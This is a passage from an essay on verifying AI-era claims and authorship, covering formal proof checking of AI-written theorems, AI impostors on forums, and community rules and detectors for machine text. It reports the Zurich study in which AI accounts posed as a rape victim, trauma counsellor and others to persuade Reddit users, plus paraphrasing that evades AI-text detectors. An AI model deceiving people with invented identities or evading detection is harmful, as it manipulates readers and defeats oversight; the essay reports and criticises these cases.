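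Comparator accepts only statements that are literally identical, not ones that mean roughly the same, as Hanson and Böving (2026) explained on Lean's discussion forum. Böving refuses nearly all requests for extra options so that users always know what a "yes" means. Lean's reference manual calls this level of checking the "gold standard" and recommends it for high-risk cases such as competitions with large prizes and proofs from unaligned AI. Rute (2025) argued in *Does anyone use Comparator?* that mathematicians "absolutely need tools like this" now that a person often supplies the target and an AI system supplies the proof.

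With Comparator, somebody still has to read the challenge file to check what the theorem means, though that file is usually much shorter than the proof. Karazoupis ran the false Goldbach theorem through an online version of Comparator, and the theorem passed all six kernel checks. The Lean file for the paper on Lech's conjecture is also in a folder of Comparator challenges. A match there confirms the corollary but provides no evidence about the conjecture.

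### Two proofs from November 2026

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture. The conjecture concerns two formulas for combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. As Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains, computers can compute the determinant quickly even for large tables, but Valiant conjectured that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. Anthropic's proof includes 73,000 lines of Lean and OpenAI's includes 440,000, according to ifeng's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report.

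To know what the Lean files prove, a reader has to know which numbers the circuits may use. In an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A statement that the permanent is hard in every arithmetic would therefore be false, and Lean would accept no proof of it. It would be harder to notice if the definition mistakenly limited circuits to natural numbers. The circuits could not subtract, and mathematicians have known since the early 1980s that computing the permanent without subtraction requires enormous circuits. The theorem would have the same famous name but would be a much older and weaker result.

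The first outside comments were mostly about methods. Zhang (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, quotes Tom Gur of Cambridge, who thought the work went far beyond earlier mathematical techniques. Two days after the release, according to Naru News, no mathematician had yet worked through Anthropic's proof by hand. Two formalisations should make the definitions easier to check. If somebody proves in Lean that one company's statement implies the other's, the first can be too weak only if the second is too weak as well.

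Outside experts examined the statement much more closely in the case of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI gave its proof that the theory exists to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians. On 3 November the committee announced that it was checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

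In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues report that the check showed the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee says that for a problem like this one, a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and the hard question is whether the theorem is the one the company announced.

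An earlier result shows how an existence theorem can be too weak. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, proved in Lean that the free field, a simple theory whose particles don't interact, satisfies a standard list of axioms for a quantum field theory. A theorem stating only that some theory satisfies those axioms would therefore be true because of the free field alone. An existence theorem about Yang–Mills theory must also specify that the theory in question is Yang–Mills.

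The committee could do this because its members had spent their careers on such questions. It took them several weeks, and they drew criticism for withholding the proof during that time. They have since released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed, and can't promise to review every other submission they receive. A flood of valid proofs could overwhelm such groups even if no kernel ever made a mistake.

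### Formulas without a checker

Most fields that use symbols have no proof checker. Physicists share a formalism, but they write their derivations partly in words and rely on readers to see that an equation expresses the intended idea. In 2025, *Physics Letters B* published a paper by the physicist Steve Hsu on whether certain changes to quantum mechanics are compatible with relativity. The main idea came from GPT-5. Woit (2025) recounts in *Theoretical Physics Slop* that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim read the paper and took a while to realise it was wrong.

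A commenter on Woit's post describes the mistake as using criteria for one thing to show another. Another thinks Woit's word for the paper, "nonsense", is too harsh. Oppenheim expects more papers that "pass peer review because they look technically correct" and whose sophisticated formalism makes the results impressive.

Lean might not have caught this mistake. It would have verified the algebra, and if the file had defined "compatible with relativity" as passing the paper's criterion, it would also have accepted the conclusion. But the author would have had to state that definition in one place, where other physicists could have tested it on theories they already knew to be compatible or incompatible, as in the Goldbach example.

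Lean would help Kuhn's two physicists, who have different ideas of resistance, even less. One physicist could define resistance as voltage divided by current and prove Ohm's law immediately. The other could treat resistance as a separate quantity and enter the law as an assumption. A reader of the two files would see at once that they differ, which the textbooks didn't reveal. But neither file connects the symbol R to a measuring instrument, so Lean's kernel can't check whether an experimenter has applied the symbol correctly.

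### Protecting a shared library

Lean users protect their most important definitions by keeping them in a shared library called Mathlib, which human experts check carefully and Buzzard considers trustworthy. When an author states a theorem in Mathlib's terms, readers can skip most of the work of answering Pollack's second question, because they don't have to re-examine the definition of a prime number or a group. Pollack foresaw this in 1997, when he wrote that if mathematicians ever did all their work with accepted formal definitions, nobody would need to ask whether a string of symbols was really Fermat's Last Theorem.

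Mathlib's maintainers accept code that people have written with AI, but they ask contributors to disclose this and to understand and answer for what they submit. The kernel already rejects invalid proofs, but these requirements are still needed for definitions. A clumsy proof does users little harm, while a wrong definition changes the meaning of every later theorem that uses it. Reviewers can also question a contributor's explanation of why a definition is right, and a kernel check gives them no such explanation.

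Mathlib can grow only as fast as experts can review it, and AI systems already need definitions that it lacks. In November 2026, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib just to state the problem. AI-generated libraries such as Tau Ceti can fill these gaps quickly. But if experts later add their own definitions of the sporadic groups to Mathlib, the same names will have two definitions, and mathematicians could cite a theorem about one as if it were about the other.

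Formal languages offer a better way than ordinary words to settle such a conflict. Mathematicians can state in Lean that the two definitions cover the same groups, and then try to prove it. If they succeed, theorems about one carry over to the other. If they find a group that fits only one, they know where the definitions differ and can decide which one they meant.

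## Whether knowing the canonical texts protects a community

Mathematicians can try to prove that two definitions cover the same groups. Most communities have no such test and rely on members who have read the same books. Some hope that this reading also protects them. A member who knows the classic writings on bias, manipulation and argument should recognise bad arguments, and should recognise impostors because they haven't done the reading. The rationalist community around the forum LessWrong has more reason than most to hope so, because it formed around the Sequences, a series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky on how to think more clearly.

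Knowing the canonical texts may not protect a community. A language model trained on the same texts can reproduce the signs members use to recognise one another. An attacker can read any defence the texts describe. And people who know about a bias often still show it.

### What a membership marker is worth

Suppose that members of a forum show they belong by making apt references to its canonical texts. Such a reference appears in 80% of members' posts and 5% of outsiders' posts. A reader who thinks a post equally likely to come from either group, and then sees the marker, can use Bayes' rule to work out the chance that a member wrote it:

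(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.94

Suppose members and outsiders each write 100 posts, and an apt reference to the canonical texts appears in 80 of the members' posts and 5 of the outsiders'. Members then wrote 80 of the 85 posts that contain a reference. If the outsiders write with a model that supplies an apt reference 80% of the time, 80 posts from each group contain one. The chance that a member wrote a post with a reference falls to 50%, the same as for a post picked at random.

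Looking for more markers doesn't help if a model has learned them from the archive. Two independent markers with the original rates would each multiply the odds by 16, giving 256 to 1 in favour of a member, but once a model uses both as often as members do, neither marker changes the odds. If the model puts a reference in 95% of its posts, finding one slightly lowers the chance that the writer is a member, to 46%. The word "delve" may now count against writers in the same way, because models overuse it.

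Even odds also overstate the share of posts that come from members on a flooded forum. If members write 40 posts and outsiders write 1,000, the original marker raises the chance that a post is from a member from about 4% to 39%. Once outsiders use the model, that chance stays at about 4%.

### How closely models imitate a writer

Experiments can test whether models match members' markers this well. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, meaning they continued its training on those texts. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best ones. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work identified his answer among the five 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%.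 On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

The experts' expertise still helped, since they chose Dennett's answer about four times as often as the average machine answer. But they could compare the machine answers with the real one, which a forum reader doesn't have, and GPT-3 is a very old model.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and writers from top US creative-writing programmes imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers saw one human and one AI imitation, without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style. The table shows how often they chose the AI version; the first row is calculated from the study's odds ratios.

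| How the AI learned the style | Trained writers | General readers | Flagged by an AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and sample passages | About 29% | About 51% | 97% |
| Fine-tuning on the author's complete works | 74% | 80% | 3% |

The trained writers could tell the difference when the AI worked from a prompt, but general readers could not. After fine-tuning, both groups thought the AI was the better mimic. Fine-tuning a model and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author, and how much an author had written made little difference to the result. An attacker could probably do the same with a forum's archive or the work of a field's best-known essayist.

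The human passages in this study were also imitations, so the study shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate an author better than a skilled writer can, not that readers would mistake its prose for Margaret Atwood's. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar reversal, along with interviews conducted with the writers afterwards. Many who discovered that they preferred the AI's prose began to say that the value of writing lay in the process and intention behind it. This is close to how researchers already treat a report of an experiment, which is worth reading because somebody ran the experiment.

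Language models have had more trouble imitating ordinary people than famous authors. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models five samples of a person's writing and asked them to continue in the same style. A detector classified fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's imitations of Reddit users as human-written, and about 21% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six newer models on 100 Amazon reviewers, and most failed to match the reviewers' styles. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but largely by copying. With a simple prompt, it reproduced 743 sentences word for word from the samples, whereas the reviewers repeated only 58 of their own sentences from one set of reviews to another.

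These models worked from prompts, the method that also failed with the trained writers. Passing as a particular person is also harder than passing as a member, because an impostor joining a forum needn't sound like any particular member. Gupta and Ishihara found that writers with a consistent style were easier to imitate. If that holds for groups, a community with a strong house style would also be easier to imitate, though nobody seems to have tested this.

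Models have already learned a good deal about how individual members write. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked them to name its author without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of some 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. It also gave the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. The model may have identified reviewers partly by their subject rather than their style, and a model that can recognise a style may not be able to write in it. Accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing a model had probably seen in training, and Claude Opus 5.5 could not identify who wrote any of 91 stories by unknown authors. Models are therefore likely to have learned the styles of prolific members best,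 and readers also tend to trust these members most.

### Impostors on r/changemyview

The closest thing to a field test took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly took part through 34 AI-run accounts. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how language models drafted sixteen replies to each post and another model picked the winner in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked each winning reply for harmful content before it was posted.

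| Who replied | Share of replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% |
| AI that also had guesses about the poster's age, gender, politics and so on | 18% |
| AI fine-tuned on replies that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The researchers fine-tuned one model to match the forum's style and unwritten norms, and it did worst of the three. Matching the forum's style therefore doesn't seem to explain why the other replies were effective. The comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuned version used only GPT-4o, while the others used several models.

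The 3% for human users is easy to beat, since it includes hurried, single-draft replies. The researchers also discarded more than half of the posts they had replied to because those posts had since been deleted. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers*).

According to the abstract, no user ever said they suspected that AI had written the comments. Reddit itself may have detected the accounts during the study. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* asks why the company, if it could detect them then, banned them only after the moderators complained.

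The accounts also lied about who they were. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists personas that included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments the moderators released. In about 43% of them the account claimed some identity, and 65% appealed to personal experience. Knowing the classic texts on argument helps little against an invented life story, because the story may contain no fallacy.

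Jaidka and Ahmed found that the comments appealed to authority more often than human replies on the forum, disagreed more bluntly and relied more on outside sources. This pattern became visible only when somebody collected all the comments, because the accounts had spread them over 1,515 threads and hardly anyone would have seen two in the same discussion.

The forum's users are practised arguers, but they don't share a body of specialist knowledge. In a specialist field of a hundred people, somebody would probably ask the trauma counsellor where they had trained. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article described a harm that would arise even if every impostor were caught. The commenter is willing to be persuaded online only by someone who seems to be a real person, and expects to stop being open to persuasion there if AI accounts become common.

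### Defences that the attacker has read

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Systems eventually leak, and a key is much easier to replace than a system. A community applying this principle would assume that an attacker has read every canonical text and ask which defences still work.

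Membership markers don't. Published advice on spotting bad arguments is better, but an attacker can use it too. Suppose members have a routine for testing arguments that lets through 30% of the flawed ones. An attacker who knows the routine can try it in private on sixteen flawed drafts, as many as the Zurich system wrote for each post. If the drafts pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

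1 − 0.7¹⁶ ≈ 0.997

So a routine that stops 70% of careless bad arguments would stop hardly any that an attacker had prepared against it. In practice, the attacker might do worse than this, because the drafts might share a flaw that the routine always catches.

None of this is a reason to keep the texts secret. Cryptographers publish their ciphers so that others can find the weaknesses, and some defences work however well an attacker knows them. Anyone can read the code of Lean's kernel, but unless it has a bug, this doesn't help them get an invalid proof accepted. Similarly, an attacker asked to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet must understand the subject to pass, even if they know exactly what the test is.

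### Knowing about a bias and having it

Philosophers are a good test of the benefits of reading because they know the standard moral puzzles and have often taught them. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups a series of moral scenarios in different orders. The order affected all the groups' judgements to a similar degree, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This matters for redefinition as well as persuasion. If the order of examples can change the principle an expert draws from them, whoever arranges the examples has some influence over experts as well as newcomers like the boy at Kuhn's zoo.

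A second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), added a well-known puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. A programme described as saving 200 of them tends to sound better than one described as leaving 400 to die, although the outcomes are the same. The wording swayed philosophers no less than other academics. Making them wait before answering and encouraging them to think of other ways to describe the case did not reduce the effect.

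One reply is that experts' judgements differ from lay people's in ways these puzzles miss. Tobia et al. called the evidence that philosophers are no more reliable "limited" at the time. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a later guest post on Daily Nous, reports that other studies have since confirmed the order effects, even in people who know the cases. A better reply may be that the experiments measure one person's verdict on one occasion, whereas a philosopher writing a paper spends months on it and has colleagues who met the examples in a different order.

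Being able to name a bias may even make people overconfident. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich studied the bias blind spot, the tendency to think that other people are more biased than oneself. They found this blind spot for many classic biases, and it was, if anything, slightly larger in people with higher cognitive ability. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

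Yudkowsky had warned LessWrong's readers about this in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), which argues that a list of biases gives people more ways to dismiss arguments they already dislike. The essay cites research by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, in which politically knowledgeable people were more prone to this because they had more material for counterarguments. As an example of the danger, Yudkowsky recalls telling his mother that experts are often overconfident, then hastily adding that she should apply this even-handedly, including to herself. She was delighted and said she would use the idea all the time.

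Suspicion of machine text can serve the same purpose. In a survey for *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), students read an exchange about ghosting, or cutting off contact without explanation. One person said it was never acceptable, another replied that some situations were more complicated, and the first answered, "this feels very chatgpt". Some students took this as an attempt to undermine the other person or end the discussion. A community that teaches its members to watch for machine-style writing also gives them a way to avoid answering an objection.

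### What happened to some readers of the Sequences

The rationalist community gives some idea of how well reading the canonical texts protects against human manipulation. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an article in Asterisk magazine, Brennan describes perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs that grew up within the community. Some did no harm, but others left members traumatised. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with such groups.

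In one of them, Black Lotus, members deferred to a leader who supposedly understood the group's framework best. The leader explained everyone's choices by hidden selfish motives, and one interviewee took a long time to trust people again. Knowing about bias would have offered little protection, since the literature on bias teaches people to look for hidden motives. Brennan also suggests that distrust of ordinary experts can make people more vulnerable. Someone who concludes that society is wrong, and that they can't do better alone, may look for a person who seems to know better. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor told Brennan that such people "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities".

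Some groups had no manipulator. Interviewees said that no single person was to blame at Leverage Research, which developed its own theory of psychology. Its researchers first used "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that supposedly pass from one person to another, but over time many came to believe that the occult was a real and powerful way to influence the subconscious. Eventually, deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around people's beliefs about demons and magic. The meaning of a key term had changed greatly among people who prided themselves on careful thought, without any AI system being involved.

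Brennan describes the wider community as remarkably functional and credits it with taking COVID-19 and the risks of AI seriously early on. The article also can't show that the Sequences failed to protect people who would otherwise have been safe, because, according to Brennan, their promise of a better way to think appeals particularly to people with serious problems in their lives, who are easier to exploit. The groups that wrote software, published papers or built things regularly did work whose results could prove them wrong. Brennan noticed that these groups tended to stay healthy, while those that spent their days discussing psychology and each other tended not to.

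### Inoculation

Experiments on inoculation give more support to the idea that people can learn to resist manipulation. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire found that people defended a belief better if they had first read weak arguments against it, along with rebuttals. He used beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People who had read only arguments in favour of the belief gave it up more easily when somebody attacked it.

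Newer versions teach people about techniques instead of particular claims. In the game *Bad News*, players run a fake-news business and learn techniques such as impersonating experts and stirring up emotion. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported that short videos on such techniques, shown as YouTube ads, improved viewers' recognition of them by about 5%. The gain is small, but the videos can reach millions of people.

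Critics dispute what the games teach. Suppose that before playing, people believe 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, and that afterwards they believe 70% and 28%. In the standard model of such judgements, their ability to tell true from false is the same as before, and they have only become more suspicious. A test that used only false headlines would still show a clear improvement. When Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier studies of the games in 2023, they found mostly increased suspicion. A 2025 meta-analysis of 33 experiments by Almog Simchon and colleagues, some of whom had developed the interventions, found that people did become better at telling true from false, with no general rise in suspicion.

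Even if the meta-analysis is right, the lessons may not transfer to a research community. The videos and games cover fairly crude techniques, like scapegoating and false dilemmas. The AI systems that out-argued champion debaters did so by supplying many checkable claims, as a good review article does. If the critics are right, the lessons would also lead members to believe fewer true results.

### Recognising a style and checking a claim

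The canonical texts teach members to recognise a competent insider's style, but they also teach the subject. Kuhn's physics students could follow a chapter perfectly and then fail the exercises. A model's fluent use of the vocabulary shows only that it has learned the chapter. Readers who have done the exercises hardly need to consider how a text sounds, because they can test its claim on a problem whose answer they know. Specialists caught the mistake in Hsu's technically impressive paper and the weakness in OpenAI's first Yang–Mills theorem.

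Experts also miss many errors. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues sent reviewers for the medical journal BMJ papers that each contained nine deliberately inserted major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine in the first paper, and training them made little difference. At that rate, three referees working independently would all miss a given error about 36% of the time. The rate would be the same for a paper written by an AI system, unless its style made the reviewers read less carefully.

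Expert readers can best check a post when everything they need is on the page. If an outsider posts a sound derivation, they can verify it, and the community can use it whoever or whatever wrote it. Their expertise helps much less when the post reports that a laboratory ran all three tests for a robust result and that the result passed. They can judge whether the numbers are plausible, but a model that knows the field can make up plausible numbers. Unless they repeat the tests, they have to find out whether anyone vouches for the claim and whether that person is reliable.

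## Rules, detectors and identity checks that keep machine text out

If a language model wrote the report of an experiment, there may be nobody to vouch for it. Many communities now have rules against machine-written text, but people disagree about what readers lose when a machine does the writing.

### Whether machine text is testimony

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 LessWrong post, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that readers care mainly about the thinking behind the words. People who assert something implicitly commit to using terms roughly as hearers understand them, having good reasons for the claim, and answering questions about it. Hearers remember who turned out to be right and trust them accordingly. Someone who posts a model's text under their own name appears to make these commitments without having done the thinking needed to keep them.

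Assertions also let a community trace a claim to its origin. In one of Benson-Tilsen's examples, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has one witness instead of two. A claim that originates in machine text can't be traced back to any witness.

Benson-Tilsen argues that readers need to know where a text came from to decide whether to believe the parts that are hard to check and whom to ask about them. This is in reply to the objection that two identical texts must have the same effect on a reader, whatever their authors were thinking. Benson-Tilsen also sees little reason to post machine text. If it contains something surprising that the poster hasn't investigated, the poster doesn't know enough to publish it. A poster who has investigated could write something better, and if nothing in the text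 is surprising, nobody needs it. The poster could instead publish the short note they would have given the model.

Critics replied that many texts are valuable no matter who wrote them. One critic listed a Lean proof, code that draws a new kind of fractal, and forecasts from a system with a better record than human experts. Benson-Tilsen largely agreed, but said the list left out texts in which people stake their reputation on claims that are hard to verify, or describe their own experience.

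Another commenter compared two imaginary posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved math problem. The other collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. If both turned out to be machine-written, the number would still be useful because anyone could check it, but the accounts would be worthless. This comparison seems a better guide than either side's general claim, because it makes the need for testimony depend on how much of a text readers can check for themselves.

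Benson-Tilsen's claim that LLM text has no investigating mind behind it has become harder to defend. Commenters disputed it at the time, and an AI agent has since gathered and analysed the data for Contaldi's study of arXiv. But Benson-Tilsen adds that even if LLMs do have minds, their text is not the poster's testimony. A commenter pointed out that the same is true of text by human ghostwriters, who were never much of a problem because they cost far more than a model.

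A harder objection is that people have always repeated things they haven't checked. One critic recalled taking Wikipedia at face value for years. Benson-Tilsen answered that repeating a little-read Wikipedia page without citing it is about as bad as slipping in paragraphs from an LLM. That answer is consistent, but a lot of human writing fails its standard.

Most real cases mix human and machine writing. Commenters discussed a LessWrong post that its author had drafted and then revised with Claude. One worried that sentences such as a memory of being online as a teenager would be false testimony if Claude had made them up. The author then published the original draft, which contained those sentences. The memories were real, but whether Claude had "generated" the post depended on the definition of the word.

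### Where communities draw the line

The rules in force differ in what they count as machine text and in who or what enforces them.

| Community | What the rules forbid | What they allow | Main enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | LLM-written or heavily LLM-edited text outside a labelled block | Light editing, help with research | Detector and moderators |
| EA Forum | Spam, but not AI writing as such | AI writing, with a label | Detector assigns the label |
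| Hacker News | Generated or AI-edited comments | No AI writing | Moderators and users |
| English Wikipedia | Generating or rewriting article text | Basic copyediting of one's own text, translation | Editors |
| arXiv | LLM output that the authors did not check | Any AI help the authors answer for | One-year ban |
| SocArXiv | Generated text used verbatim, fake data | Disclosed translation, copyediting and analysis | Moderators' judgement |

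LessWrong has already changed its approach to AI text once. The *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* of March 2025 let established members use AI help if they vouched for everything in the result, spent at least a minute on every 50 words, and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. First-time writers could not use AI text at all. The moderators later admitted that the policy had amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on newcomers and very inconsistently on everyone else.

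*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* announced new rules in March 2026 that were influenced by Benson-Tilsen's argument. Members can publish as much machine text as they like in blocks that name the model. The site automatically rejects a post, whoever wrote it, if the text outside those blocks scores too high on an AI-text detector.

The AI researcher Neel Nanda described dictating a rough draft, having Gemini turn it into prose in Nanda's own style, and then editing the result. The rules, read literally, seemed to require a label on several of Nanda's best-known posts. The moderators said those posts were fine, partly because the detector gave them a score of zero. Nanda suggested that authors could instead declare that they stood by a text as if they had written every word. A moderator replied that people, including many long-standing members, are surprisingly bad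 at judging whether this is true.

The LessWrong rules apply to wording, so an author can take facts and arguments from an LLM, rewrite them by hand and publish them without a label. One commenter thought readers needed to know whether the facts and arguments came from an LLM more than they needed to know who chose the words. Commenters also discussed a post on solar storms that used LLMs for research, which the moderators had picked out for special attention. Another commenter said an expert had judged its plasma physics mostly wrong. A moderator conceded that the post had more errors than it should have, but thought its main point was sound and that the errors shouldn't be blamed on LLM use.

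The EA Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with limited resources, first asked authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. This failed because authors who had used AI only for research added notices they didn't need, and some low-effort machine-written posts opened with an assurance that the author had edited them substantially. In July 2026 the moderators stopped asking for disclosure. The detector Pangram now assigns each post to one of four bands, from no label to almost entirely AI-written, and authors can appeal.

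Disclosure rules can also penalise honest authors. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (Li, 2026) examined 15 policy documents from major publishers and AI conferences and found that they require authors to disclose AI use but rarely tell reviewers how to treat the disclosure. A reviewer who dislikes AI can mark down an author who admits to using it, and will treat one who used it without saying so as a careful writer.

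On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, the moderator dang once explained that generated comments had never been allowed, but was reluctant to add this to the written guidelines while users were handling the problem well. Hacker News' *Guidelines* now forbid both generated and AI-edited comments because the site is "for conversation between humans". *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN* objects that this judges an argument by its source, and that nobody minds if a friend proofreads a comment. The objection is stronger for editing than for generation, because commenters can still answer replies whether a friend or a model corrected their text, and people writing in a second language need such corrections most.

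### Wikipedia's ban and the burden of proof

English Wikipedia's editors adopted a ban on AI-generated content on 20 March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The old guideline had only barred people from generating whole new articles. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the change, was worried about AI agents that can edit around the clock. Earlier in March, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles.

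Under the new guideline, *Writing articles with large language models*, editors may still use an LLM to suggest refinements to their own prose, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. The guideline warns that a model can go beyond what an editor asked and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text. The same kind of change in meaning occurred in the student essays about self-driving cars, where a model asked to correct the grammar reversed a premise. Wikipedia's information page *Large language models* therefore defines basic copyediting narrowly, to include fixing a comma or splitting a long sentence but not rephrasing a paragraph.

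According to that page, the ban also lets an editor remove text without finding a particular false statement, if an LLM certainly or almost certainly wrote it. Anyone who wants to keep the text must instead show that it meets Wikipedia's standards. For an article like the one on the invented Ottoman fortress, this could save the editor hours of looking up sources.

Wikipedia's guideline saves editors work only when they know that a machine wrote the text. It acknowledges that some people simply write like LLMs, and tells editors not to punish anyone for style alone but to look at whether the text follows the site's other policies. In doubtful cases, editors therefore still have to check sources. Since September 2026 the site has also warned users who paste in text that still carries a chatbot's hidden metadata. The warning catches people who didn't know the rule and some who did.

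SocArXiv avoids part of this problem by refusing certain kinds of paper, whoever wrote them. Its moderators had received a paper that was dull and superficial but statistically competent. They would have accepted it a few years earlier. Under the *AI Policy* (2026), they now reject broad "proposed framework" papers and reviews that add nothing new, unless these have passed peer review or the author appeals successfully. They also list warning signs, such as fanciful equations and papers broken into many short sections. They expect models to learn these rules from training text and produce papers that comply.

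Cohen says the moderators will rely on their own judgement and won't join a technological arms race. This spares authors from a detector's errors but exposes them to the moderators' tastes. An independent scholar with an ambitious theory and no training in academic style could show several of the warning signs without using AI.

In late 2025 arXiv made a similar rule for computer science, requiring review articles and position papers to pass peer review before they are posted. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) tested the reasoning behind it. Machine text was more common in reviews than in other papers, but reviews are so much rarer that the other papers included almost six times as many machine-written ones. The rule could therefore stop at most about one in seven machine-written papers. It would also affect some subjects much more than others, and could cut papers on computers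 and society by 50%. People who write surveys themselves, which newcomers to a field rely on, now have to wait for a journal or conference to review their work before they can post it.

### What detectors get wrong

Early detectors were inaccurate. In 2023 Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools, and none reached 80% accuracy. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors classified 61% of them as machine-written, although they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren.

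Many of these detectors measured how predictable each word was to a language model, because models tend to choose likely words. People writing in a second language also use common words and simple constructions, so the detectors mistook their essays for machine text. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the share flagged fell to about 12%, so a student could avoid a false accusation by having AI revise the essay.

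Newer detectors are trained on large numbers of human and machine texts, and the best are much more accurate. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared four of them, and only Pangram could limit wrongly flagged human texts to one in 200 without missing much machine text. The EA Forum's moderators also found it remarkably accurate. In March 2025 one LessWrong moderator expected to lose the ability to spot machine text within months, but a year later the site relied on a detector more than ever.

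Even a low false-positive rate matters when most posts are human. Suppose a forum receives 950 human posts and 50 machine-written ones, and its detector catches 90% of the machine text and wrongly flags 1% of the human posts. It flags 45 machine posts and about 10 human ones, so roughly one flag in six is wrong. On the flooded forum, with 40 good human posts and 1,000 machine-written ones, it would flag 900 machine posts and probably no human ones. A larger share of flags will therefore be wrong on a healthy forum that installs a detector as a precaution than on a flooded one.

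The harm from a false flag depends on what the community does with it. On the EA Forum, the author gets a label and can dispute it. On LessWrong, the author loses the post until a moderator steps in. On AskHistorians, experts left after others wrongly accused them. A false flag harms a newcomer more than an established member, because nobody knows the newcomer's earlier writing and the newcomer may not know whom to complain to.

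Some people also try to evade detectors. In 2023 Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues built a paraphrasing model and tested it against DetectGPT, a detector they set to wrongly flag 1% of human writing. DetectGPT caught 70% of machine texts before paraphrasing and about 5% afterwards. Jabarian and Imas found that the detector Pangram held up well against a commercial tool that disguises machine text. But imitations by models fine-tuned on one author's works almost always escaped detection, so a detector that catches a model's default style may also miss text from a model trained on a community's archive.

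Authors on the EA Forum can see their post's label by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. This is fair to honest authors, who can find out about a false flag before anyone else does, but it also lets dishonest ones keep rewriting and saving a machine-written post until the label disappears.

There is a mathematical limit on how well any detector can do. Let D be the total variation distance between human and machine writing, which is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if no text could have come from both. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues proved in 2023 that the chance of a detector rating a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text is at most

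1/2 + D − D²/2

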